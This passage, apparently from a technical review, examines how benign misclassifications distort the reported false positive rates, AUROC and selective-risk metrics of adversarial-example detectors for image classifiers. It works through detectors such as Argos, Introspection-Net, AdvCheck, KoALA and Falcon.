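Kiani and colleagues used two classifiers, one with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one with 74% accuracy on a 16-class subset of ImageNet. They write that the classifier's accuracy does not affect their detector's performance. That can be true of the detection rate at a fixed threshold, but not of the false positive rate if the benign inputs include misclassified images. They set the threshold so that 95% of benign images raise no alarm. If those images include misclassified ones, a less accurate classifier will usually need a higher threshold,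 and the detector will then catch fewer attacks.

The formula is exact for one classifier at one threshold. Applying the same alarm rates to another classifier is a guess, because a more accurate classifier makes different errors, which may be harder or easier to detect.

The formula can sometimes bound a rate that a paper doesn't report. Since a_c can't be negative, a_m can't exceed the false positive rate divided by e. With a false positive rate of 5% and an error rate of 26%, the detector flags at most 19% of the errors. With an error rate of 5%, the limit is 100%, so the published figures don't narrow the range of a_m.

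When a test pools successful and failed attacks, the detection rate is an average of the rates for the two groups, weighted by their sizes. If a detector flags 90% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones, and half of the attacks succeed, the pooled rate is 55%. Kiani and colleagues leave failed attacks out of their detection rates and describe this as common practice. The alarm rate on failed attacks should be reported separately.

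### AUROC mixes the same way

The AUROC for attacks against benign inputs compares a random attack with a random benign input. That benign input is also correctly classified with probability 1 − e and misclassified with probability e, so

A = (1 − e) A_c + e A_m,

where A_c is the AUROC for attacks against correctly classified inputs and A_m is the AUROC for attacks against benign misclassifications.

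Suppose another detector has an A_c of 0.97 and an A_m of 0.65. The overall AUROC is 0.954 when the classifier's error rate is 5%, and 0.887 when it is 26%. The detector is only slightly better than chance at telling attacks from ordinary errors, even when its overall AUROC is as high as 0.954. If A_m fell to 0.5, which is chance level, the overall AUROC at the 5% error rate would still be 0.947.

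When a detector is meant to flag any wrong label, errors on benign inputs count as positives along with attacks. The pooled AUROC then depends on how many attacks the tester chose to produce. Suppose the AUROC against correctly classified inputs is 0.97 for attacks and 0.80 for errors. If the tester makes one successful attack from each of the 9,500 correctly classified images and adds the 500 errors, the pooled AUROC is 0.96. With 500 attacks and 500 errors, the same detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.885.

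### Three comparisons

Reporting three AUROCs separately avoids both problems:

- Errors against correct inputs shows whether the detector notices wrong labels that no attacker caused.
- Attacks against correct inputs shows whether it notices attacks when the classifier makes no errors of its own.
- Attacks against errors shows whether it responds to something specific to attacks, and not just to wrong labels. The attacks should match the errors in true and predicted class.

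A detector meant to flag only attacks must score them above all benign inputs, both correctly classified and misclassified. A detector meant to flag any wrong label must score attacks and misclassified benign inputs above correctly classified ones, but the order of the first two groups doesn't matter. A single score can distinguish all three groups only if they are well separated.

The AUROCs for errors against correct inputs and for attacks against correct inputs do not determine the AUROC for attacks against errors. Suppose two detectors each score 80% of errors and 80% of attacks above every correct input, and the rest below every correct input. Both detectors then have an AUROC of 0.80 for each of the first two comparisons. If one detector gives attacks and errors the same distribution of scores, its AUROC for attacks against errors is 0.50. If the other ranks its high-scoring attacks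 above every error and gives all the low-scoring attacks and errors the same score, its AUROC for attacks against errors is 0.82.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) scores errors and attacks separately, which many papers don't do. On CIFAR-10, its detector had an AUROC of 0.698 for errors and 0.979 for one iterative attack. The paper does not compare attacks with errors directly.

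They also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which is easy to misread. Their detector gives a higher score when the label is more likely to be correct, so a "positive" is most naturally a correct classification, and a "false positive" is an error the detector accepts. On that reading, their 75.4% for CIFAR-10 errors means that the detector misses about three quarters of the errors while flagging 5% of correct classifications. Swapping the positive and negative groups and reversing the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the meaning of every rate at a fixed threshold.

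### How many alarms are real attacks

Neither the false positive rate nor the AUROC shows what share of alarms in a deployed system would be attacks. That share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of attacks among all incoming inputs. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are attacks = b d / (b d + (1 − b) f).

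Suppose 10 attacks arrive among the 10,000 benign images of the running example, and the detector catches 90% of the attacks. It raises 9 alarms on attacks and 500 on benign images, so only 1.8% of its 509 alarms are correct.

If the detector's target is any wrong label, the 215 alarms on benign misclassifications are also correct. That makes 224 of the 509 alarms correct, or 44%. The alarms look far more useful under this target, mainly because benign errors are 50 times as common as attacks in this example.

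Benign misclassifications limit the share of alarms that are attacks, even for a detector that never flags a correctly classified image. Such a detector would raise 215 alarms on benign errors and 9 on attacks here, so 4% of its alarms would be attacks. For half of the alarms to be attacks, it could flag at most 9 of the 10,000 benign images, a false positive rate of 0.09%. A detector that flags 43% of benign errors can reach that rate only if the classifier is at least 99.79% accurate.

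People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. The table shows the share of alarms that would be genuine:

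| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | About 2% |

The false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson compared published intrusion detectors against a target of 70% detection at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He assumed a base rate of attacks, and image classifiers may face attacks more or less often.

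Axelsson also considered how people would respond to the alarms. He found no computer security experiments on this, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions a system can expect, rather than with the number of harmless events. In the running example, that means reporting 50 false alarms per attack alongside the 5% false positive rate.

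When attacks are rare, images that raise no alarm are almost always benign, so this is little evidence that the detector works well. In the example, only one of the 9,501 images that raise no alarm is an attack, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also be correct for 99.9% of all the images.

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than a deployed system would receive. If the tester used 10,000 attacks instead of 10, the same detector would raise 9,000 alarms on attacks and 500 on benign images, and 95% of its alarms would be attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the detection rate). It also warns that these figures mislead if the test set contains too many examples of the rare class. A tester can avoid this by measuring d and f on the test set and calculating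 precision for several plausible base rates.

### Very low false positive rates

A system that receives few attacks needs a very low false positive rate, and AUROC barely reflects a detector's performance at such rates. AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 0% to 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to it. Two detectors could therefore have AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.979 even though one catches every attack in that range and the other catches none.

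*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), which is about detecting intruders from the processes running on a computer, gives an example. If all the attacks rank between 900th and 1,000th out of 200,000 processes, the AUROC is above 0.995, but an analyst working down the list would have to examine at least 899 harmless processes before finding the first attack.

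For this reason, researchers have changed how they evaluate membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes a rival method that looked competitive by AUROC but failed at low false positive rates. *SeqMIA* (2024) reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plots the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make the low rates visible. Such plots are common in security, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023).

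Another option is the partial AUROC, which *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) describes as the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. With a cutoff of 1%, the largest possible area is 0.01, so dividing the area by 0.01 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is easier to interpret.

Benign misclassifications matter more at strict thresholds than their small weight in the AUROC suggests. Suppose the detector's scores for correctly classified images and for errors follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are set to match the running example's alarm rates of 3% for correctly classified images and 43% for errors. If the tester raises the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of correctly classified images, it still flags about 8% of the errors. This produces about 10 alarms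 on correctly classified images and 41 on errors, so errors account for about 80% of the false positives, up from 43%. Real scores may not be normal, but the share of alarms on errors will rise at strict thresholds whenever errors are more common among the highest-scoring benign images.

Measuring such low rates takes many benign inputs. With 10,000 images, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 10 alarms, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. If a detector raises no alarms on n independent inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 benign inputs with no alarms. Even if the detector raised no alarms on the 500 misclassified images, its true alarm rate on such images could be as high as 0.6%.

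### Lessons from failure detection

Failure detection is the task of predicting when a classifier's label is wrong. The standard AUROC for this task measures how well a method separates misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues against comparing methods by this AUROC alone, because some methods change how the classifier is trained and therefore which errors it makes. A method can raise the AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, if the added errors are easy to detect.

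The paper recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a measure that includes the classifier's accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs whose labels the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted labels that are wrong. In the running example, a system that withholds labels after an alarm accepts the labels of 9,500 benign images, 285 of which are wrong. Its coverage is 95%, and its selective risk is 3%, compared with a risk of 5% without the detector.

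To compute the AURC, the tester:

1. Ranks the N inputs from the most trusted to the least.
2. Computes the error rate R_k among the k most trusted inputs, for every k from 1 to N.
3. Averages these error rates: AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict whether a label is right, originally beat a simpler method on AUROC. The simpler method switches off random parts of the classifier, averages its outputs over many runs and uses the resulting confidence. This also made the classifier more accurate, so the simpler method had a lower (better) AURC on both CIFAR-10 (0.00523 against 0.00532) and CIFAR-100 (0.0670 against 0.0727). None of the published methods in the comparison consistently beat scores based on the classifier's own confidence.

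When a classifier is very confident, the computer may round many softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For one accurate CIFAR-10 network, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. A tester who uses confidence as a baseline should check for this rounding, because it could weaken the baseline and make a new detector look better than it is.

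Tests of out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data, treat benign misclassifications much as tests of adversarial detectors do. The usual test counts a detector as correct when it doesn't flag a familiar input, even if the classifier got that input wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* proposes removing these errors when the aim is to measure performance on unfamiliar classes. This makes that measurement clearer, but the errors then need a separate test, which the paper also includes.

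Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC puts too much weight on the most confident errors. If a classifier makes one error on ten inputs and that error ranks last in confidence, the AURC is 0.01. If the error ranks second, the AURC is 0.19, and moving it up to first adds another 0.10, for an AURC of 0.29.

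Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". In the same example, moving the error from second to first place raises it only from 0.09 to 0.10. For ordinary right-or-wrong labels, it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e(1 − e) + e²/2

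AUROC here measures how well the detector separates misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones. With an AUROC of 0.90, the AUGRC is 0.006 at an error rate of 5% and 0.053 at 26%. The second system is much worse because its classifier makes many more errors, even though its detector ranks them equally well.

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC favoured the method with the less accurate classifier and the poorer ranking of errors. The better method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones sharply raised its AURC. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled in the test set, so testers who use AURC have even more reason to check the labels of apparent errors.

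Both measures still average over thresholds, and AURC remains common. Gogulapati reports AURC with the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which shows performance at settings someone might use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports AURC and AUROC. It fits its combined scores on 3,080 patients, then tests them on another 3,081 and on patients from other hospitals. Testing at other hospitals is useful because the classifier's error rate and the alarm rates may both change at a new site.

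AURC also weights all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even if one makes more serious errors. The proof doesn't depend on language, so a classifier that confuses traffic signs can also have the same AURC as one that confuses dog breeds.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* evaluates systems that give each input two scores, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors, and accept a label only if both scores pass their thresholds. The same design could combine an attack score with an error score, which would allow different responses to attacks and errors. The paper's DS-F1 measure combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. DS-F1 uses the thresholds that give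 the best result on the test data, so it probably overstates what a system could achieve with thresholds set in advance.

### What to report

| Figure | State with it |
|---|---|
| Separate alarm rates for correctly classified benign inputs, benign misclassifications, successful attacks and failed attacks | Number of inputs and alarms in each group, the threshold and how the tester chose it |
| AUROC for errors against correct inputs, attacks against correct inputs, and attacks against errors | The classifier's error rate, and whether the attacks and errors have matching classes |
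| Detection rate at low false positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1% | Number of benign inputs, and the alarm rate on benign misclassifications at the same threshold |
| Share of alarms that are right | The detector's target and the assumed base rate |
| Selective risk and coverage, if the system withholds labels after an alarm | The classifier's error rate without the detector, and the share of attacks in the test |

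## How detectors have scored on benign misclassifications and on attacks

In the published tests that score benign misclassifications and attacks separately, detectors find the attacks more easily. The table lists tests with figures for both groups.

| Detector | Images | Measure | Misclassified images | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argos, Kiani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.838 | 0.971 |
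| Argos, Kiani and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, 16 classes | AUROC | 0.742 | 0.851 |
| Introspection-Net, Aigrain and Detyniecki | CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.698 | 0.890 to 0.979 |
| AdvCheck, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Share flagged | Up to 97% | 98% to 100% |
| Support vector machine, Gorbett and Blanchard | CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.939 | 0.980 to 1.000 |

The rows are hard to compare because the studies obtained their misclassified images in different ways. Argos and the support vector machine were tested on ordinary errors on test images. Chen and colleagues took errors from the training set, and Aigrain and Detyniecki seem to have produced theirs by covering part of each image. Only Gorbett and Blanchard compared attacks with errors directly, and they used a single simple attack, FGSM.

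### Regenerating part of the image from its label

Argos checks whether an image fits its label by redrawing parts of it. It uses PixelCNN++, a network that generates an image pixel by pixel, from top to bottom. The network draws each pixel from a probability distribution that depends on the pixels before it and on a class label. For a 32-by-32 image that the classifier has labelled "dog", Argos does the following:

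1. It keeps the first 8 rows, generates rows 9 to 16 as part of a dog, and copies the remaining rows from the original.
2. It makes a second version in the same way by regenerating rows 17 to 24, and a third by regenerating rows 25 to 32.
3. It joins the three generated bands under the original first 8 rows to make a fourth version.
4. It passes all four versions through the classifier and compares the results with those for the original.

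If the image shows an ordinary cat, the generated bands become more like a dog and no longer match the original. But a dog-like continuation fits the long-haired cat from the earlier example fairly well, so the score stays low. Argos should therefore miss the benign errors in which the image most resembles the wrong class, as it did with the tanker truck labelled "airplane".

The detector combines four scores. The first is the distance between the feature vectors of the original and the fourth version. The second adds up how much the class probabilities change across all four versions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The third is the probability that PixelCNN++ assigns to the image itself, and the fourth measures how typical the image's feature vector is of the predicted class. Kiani and colleagues took the last two from earlier detectors, PixelDefend and I-Defender. They trained one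 component on benign images and on DeepFool and PGD attacks, and another on benign images alone.

Kiani and colleagues write that Argos detects "approximately 75% to 83%" of naturally misclassified images. Those numbers are AUROCs, 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.742 on restricted ImageNet, which don't give the share detected at any threshold. If the scores of correct classifications and errors follow normal distributions with the same spread, then at a threshold that flags 5% of correct classifications, Argos would catch roughly 40% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 23% on restricted ImageNet.

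Under the same assumption, the missing comparison between attacks and errors would have an AUROC of about 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on restricted ImageNet. These estimates could be well off, because the assumption also implies that Argos catches 43% of attacks on restricted ImageNet, while its measured detection rates there average 63% over twelve attack settings.

Sampling error can't explain the gap in AUROC between benign misclassifications and attacks. The classifiers' accuracies imply about 500 misclassifications among the CIFAR-10 test images and 310 among those from restricted ImageNet. With samples of that size, the AUROCs for misclassifications have margins of error of roughly 2 and 3 percentage points, while the gaps are 13 and 11 points.

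Kiani and colleagues attribute the gap to the images themselves, since a naturally misclassified image is more likely to contain features of the wrong class. Their results for the separate scores suggest a second cause. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Score | DeepFool | PGD, budget 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner | Attack aimed at Argos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance to the redrawn image | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
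| Change in class probabilities | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the image | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Typicality for the predicted class | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The probability of the image is the best single score against PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It doesn't depend on the classifier's label, so an unaltered photograph of a cat has the same probability whether the classifier calls it "cat" or "dog". This score should help little in detecting benign errors, unless misclassified photographs are also unusual as photographs. Part of the advantage on attacks probably comes from traces that the perturbation leaves in the pixels. Repeating the experiment on benign errors, one score at a time, would show how large that part is.

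Argos also does worse on attacks when the classes are hard to tell apart. On restricted ImageNet, it detected 42% of DeepFool images and 45% of images from the attack aimed at Argos, at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign images. Kiani and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of generating complex images and the similarity between some classes, which also limits the classifier to 74% accuracy.

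### Logits and what softmax removes

Introspection-Net is a small network that takes a classifier's logits as input and predicts whether the classifier's predicted label is right. Aigrain and Detyniecki chose logits because softmax discards their overall level. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, 0 and −3, although the second set may reflect much weaker evidence for every class.

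On handwritten digits, the highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified images, 10.8 for BIM (an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps), 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise the probability of its target label more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's own. The target then has a high softmax probability even though the logits are low.

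A benign misclassification could have low logits too, if the image shows no class clearly. But an image with strong features of both cat and dog could have high logits for both, and a detector that flags low logits would miss it. The CIFAR-10 experiment compared Introspection-Net with the classifier's confidence and the Trust Score. The Trust Score compares the image's distance to training images of the predicted class with its distance to those of the nearest other class.

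| Group compared with correct classifications | Confidence | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| BIM | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

The misclassified images were the hardest group for Introspection-Net, but they were probably not natural errors. The digit classifier was 99.65% accurate, so Aigrain and Detyniecki made errors for it by pasting 7-by-7-pixel black patches onto test images and keeping the images it then misclassified. They write that they also "generated" the CIFAR-10 errors, apparently by the same method. The test used 2,000 misclassified images, but a classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 errors on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

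The confidence score results support the same conclusion. The AUROC here was 0.676, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for natural errors on CIFAR-10 in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, depending on the number format. Patches seem to cause unusually confident errors, perhaps because they hide the part of the image that would rule out the wrong class. The 0.698 is therefore weak evidence about how well logits detect natural errors, such as an ordinary cat labelled "dog".

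With its threshold set to flag 5% of correct classifications, Introspection-Net missed three quarters of the patched images and 72% of the DeepFool images, although its AUROC on DeepFool was 0.890. It missed only 7% of the BIM images. Confidence was a better detector than Introspection-Net for DeepFool images, which had an average confidence of just 54%.

Introspection-Net's training data gave it an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it on 700 examples from each group in the test, including every attack. They call this dependence on adversarial training data one of its main drawbacks.

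### Gradients inside the network

AdvCheck scores an image by its local gradient, the sensitivity of the predicted class's score to one hidden layer:

μ(x) = ∂y_c / ∂φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the layer's output and y_c is the score of the predicted class c. The gradient has one value for each number in that output, and a small network uses all these values to decide whether to raise an alarm. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen and colleagues trained this network on only 10 benign images and 200 images that they had caused the classifier to misclassify by adding random noise.

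This score is defined without reference to an attacker, so it should respond to any image on which the classifier behaves as it does on a noisy error. As expected, AdvCheck flagged nearly the same share of images in both cases on the same classifier, with an average of 99.6% across eight attacks and 97% on misclassified images. The five rival detectors averaged about 88% on the attacks and 70% on the misclassified images.

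The competing detectors flagged a smaller share of benign errors, which would be an advantage in a detector meant only for attacks. But they also missed more attacks, so the lower rate is little evidence in their favor. Their false positive rates ranged from 1% to 27%, so the averages don't describe detectors at comparable thresholds.

AdvCheck's reported accuracy on benign images is 100% for this classifier, so the classifier must have labeled almost all of those images correctly. It mislabels about 9% of its validation images. If AdvCheck flagged 97% of such errors in a random sample of test images, its false positive rate would be at least 8.7%.

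The misclassified images were also not a representative sample of the errors a network would make on new photographs. Half came from the training set, where a network makes few errors, and the images it does get wrong may be mislabelled or very unusual. Chen and colleagues generated the other half, which imitated bad weather, with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which networks fail.

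The thousandfold difference between the gradients of benign and attacked images may also be an effect of softmax. Chen and colleagues define y_c as the score before softmax, but if their software took it after softmax, the gradient would contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the classifier's confidence. That factor is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.0001 at 99.99%. The local gradient would then mostly be another measure of low confidence, which would explain why it flags benign errors as readily as attacks. The published results don't settle whether this happened.

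The attacks were also much stronger than usual. The PGD budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the common 8/255, so the detection rates may not hold for subtler changes. Chen and colleagues tried an attack that kept the local gradient close to its benign value, and AdvCheck still caught 82% to 96% of the images. They ran it for only ten rounds, which may have been too few to find the detector's weaknesses.

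### Distance to the features of each class

Other detectors ask whether an image's feature vector lies where its class normally lies. The Mahalanobis detector computes, for each class k,

M_k(x) = (h(x) − m_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − m_k)

where h(x) is the feature vector, m_k is the average for class k and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the features usually spread in each direction. The smallest M_k measures how far the image is from the nearest class.

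Suppose there is only one feature, which averages 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An ordinary cat at 0.5 is a quarter of a standard deviation from the cat average. The long-haired cat at 5.5 is 2.25 standard deviations from the nearer average, that of dogs, and a weakly attacked cat at 5.2 is 2.4 away, so the detector would score these two almost the same. If a strong attack moved a cat to 10, the detector could not distinguish it from an average dog. Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers, so an attack may also push an image in a direction in which no class varies much, where the detector could find it.

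Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, uses distances to neighbouring images instead of class averages. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The second pattern is typical of a point outside any cluster, whose neighbours are all about equally far away. Both an attacked image and an unaltered photo of a cat whose features lie between those of cats and dogs can produce it.

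The Trust Score, which also uses distances to images of different classes, comes closest to testing this idea. It scored 0.910 on DeepFool, which leaves images just past the boundary, and 0.561 on BIM, which pushes them deeper into the wrong class. I-Defender also scored higher on DeepFool (0.90) than on PGD (0.73) in the Argos experiment. If benign errors usually lie between two classes, detectors like these should flag them nearly as often as DeepFool images. The Trust Score reached only 0.658 on the patched images, but these were unusual errors.

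Results for LID itself are harder to use. Chen and colleagues compared AdvCheck with five other detectors, including LID. They reported that, for one CIFAR-10 classifier, LID detected about 95% of attacks on average but also flagged 27% of benign images. Some of their LID figures look doubtful. For instance, they list LID's accuracy on benign images as 51.45% for both a small traffic-sign classifier and a large ImageNet classifier, which may be a copying error.

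### When two distances disagree

*KoALA* measures the distance from an image's features to each class prototype in two ways and raises an alarm if the nearest prototype under one distance differs from the nearest under the other. It first scales the features to be positive and add up to 1. One distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which responds to small differences spread over many features. The other, which the paper calls L0, counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference.

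A detector can flag an unaltered image of a cat. For example, suppose images are described by four features, the prototypes are (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) for cat and (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) for dog, and an image of a long-haired cat has features (0.22, 0.30, 0.20, 0.28).

- The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.136 from the cat prototype and 0.104 from the dog prototype, so the first rule chooses "dog".
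- With the fraction set at 0.75, two features differ enough from the cat prototype to count, but all four differ enough from the dog prototype. The second rule chooses "cat".

The rules disagree because the cat's features lie between the two prototypes, and nobody has attacked the image.

*KoALA* proves that a small perturbation can't fool both distances at once if the prototypes of the true class and the wrong class are far enough apart in at least one feature. Classes that are easily confused are the most likely to fail this condition, since their prototypes tend to be close together. The condition also depends on the image's true class, so a deployed system can't determine which inputs the guarantee covers.

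The system made no mistakes on the test images that met the theorem's conditions. The results for the rest of the 5,000 images in each collection, under PGD, were much worse:

| Collection and budget | Images outside the conditions | Attacks counted as detected | Benign images counted as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,655 | 42% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 2,033 | 45% | 13% |
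| Tiny ImageNet, 2/255 | 4,490 | 84% | 49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 4,444 | 80% | 50% |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, only about one image in ten met the conditions. *KoALA* attributes this to the network used there, CLIP, whose extensive pretraining may have left the classes close together. The paper counts a wrong label as a false positive even if the detector raised no alarm, so the last column can't show how often benign errors raised alarms.

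The paper's other figures leave even the overall alarm rate unclear. Its tables give clean-image accuracies of 94.78%, 85.04% and 74.48% for what seems to be the same CIFAR-10 network. The paper links the measure behind the lowest figure to false alarms on clean images. If that figure counts every such alarm as a failure and the highest one doesn't, the detector withholds a correct label from about a fifth of benign images. But the counts behind the table above imply that only 5% of benign images raised an alarm or got a wrong label.

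One experiment shows that a detector can score well because the classifier performs poorly. Adding a third distance, based on the angle between vectors, raised detection on Tiny ImageNet to 94%. *KoALA* explains that attacks had pushed the features to a region where the rules based on the three distances were all close to guessing, so they rarely agreed. A benign image that none of the rules can classify reliably would also make them disagree and raise an alarm.

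Detectors that compare the labels of two networks have a different weakness, which is that both networks may make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues tested MIAED, which raises an alarm when a second network gives a different label from the main classifier. Its false positive rate on ImageNet was 10.56%, while the main classifier was wrong on 21.2% of test images. If the test included those misclassified images, MIAED flagged at most half of them, and the two networks gave the same wrong label to the rest. Such shared mistakes seem most likely between similar classes.

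### Changes under noise or squeezing

Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it, and compares the class probabilities before and after. One way to score the change is to add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If smoothing changes the probabilities of cat, dog and frog from 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02 to 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the score is 0.52. For an ordinary cat image whose probabilities change from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the score is 0.04.

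The first set of numbers could come from a weak attack or from a long-haired cat near the decision boundary. Bahat and colleagues observed this overlap with their flipping score, which works on the same principle. Published scores for feature squeezing on attacks vary too much, even within one paper, to compare with its scores on benign misclassifications. Shen and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured detection rates as low as 5%. *KoALA* reports 5% for FGSM and 14% for Carlini-Wagner, far below its figure for PGD.

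Falcon, the 2026 detector by Shen and colleagues, adds noise that it designs for each image. One network compresses the image and reconstructs it, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction becomes the noise pattern. A second network chooses the strength of the noise. Falcon then compares the classifier's output before and after adding it:

score = F + (1 − cos(y₁, y₂))

F is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and cos(y₁, y₂) is the cosine similarity between the two sets of probabilities. For the two examples above, the scores would be 1.13 and less than 0.001. The formula puts most of the weight on whether the label changes, which depends largely on how close the image is to the decision boundary.

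Shen and colleagues support the method by showing that an unaltered image tolerates more noise than its attacked copy. In their example, the attacked copy of a soccer ball picture changed label at a noise strength of 0.1, and the original at about 2.4. They report the same pattern for pairs from three image collections. But a detector receives one image at a time, so it can't compare an attacked copy with its original. An unaltered cat image that changes label at 0.3 may tolerate more noise than its own attacked copy but less than the attacked copy of a frog image.

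At a 5% false positive rate, Falcon caught 85% to 94% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 89% to 94% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is remarkable if the benign test images included the classifier's errors. The classifier mislabelled 21.2% of images, so Falcon would have flagged at most 24% of the errors while catching about nine in ten attacks. That would be better separation of errors from attacks than in any of the tests at the start of this section. If Shen and colleagues left the errors out, the result doesn't show whether Falcon can tell errors from attacks. Separate false positive rates for correctly classified and misclassified benign images would settle the question.

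The same experiments give a firmer result for another detector, whose false alarms were mostly on correctly classified images. Shen and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, and raised an alarm when the label changed. On CIFAR-10, the detector's false positive rate was 12.24%, but the classifier was wrong on only 5.25% of images. Even if the detector flagged every error, at least 57% of the false alarms must have been on correctly classified images. On CelebA, where the false positive rate was 24% and the classifier's error rate was 4.8%, that share was at least 80%.

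An attacker can also reduce sensitivity to noise. Using an attack designed to evade detectors, Shen and colleagues cut the detection rate of feature squeezing to 0.14%. Falcon's rate against the same attack was 64%. They also tried two other PGD attacks designed with full knowledge of Falcon. When the attack changed only the regions most important to the label, Falcon detected 90% to 98% of images on the four collections. When the attack targeted both the classifier and Falcon, it detected 60% to 69%.

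In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a detector for a classifier that sorts network traffic into harmless connections and intrusions. The detector flags a connection if its features resemble one class but the classifier gives it the other label, or if a small amount of noise is likely to change its label. The first check relies on the fact that an attacker must keep a disguised intrusion working, so the intrusion usually still resembles others.

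These checks can give different results for an unaltered intrusion that the classifier wrongly calls harmless. If the connection resembles other intrusions and the classifier has drawn its boundary in the wrong place, the first check finds a mismatch. The same would happen with a cat that looks like other cats but that the classifier calls "dog" because of a green background. If the connection really looks like harmless traffic, the label fits and only the noise check can raise an alarm, as with the long-haired cat.

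The detector MANDA caught 98.41% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a 5% false positive rate on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector. They counted any alarm on an unaltered connection as a false positive. This would include an alarm on an intrusion that the classifier had missed, even though such an alarm would be especially useful to the people protecting the network.

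### Traces in the pixels

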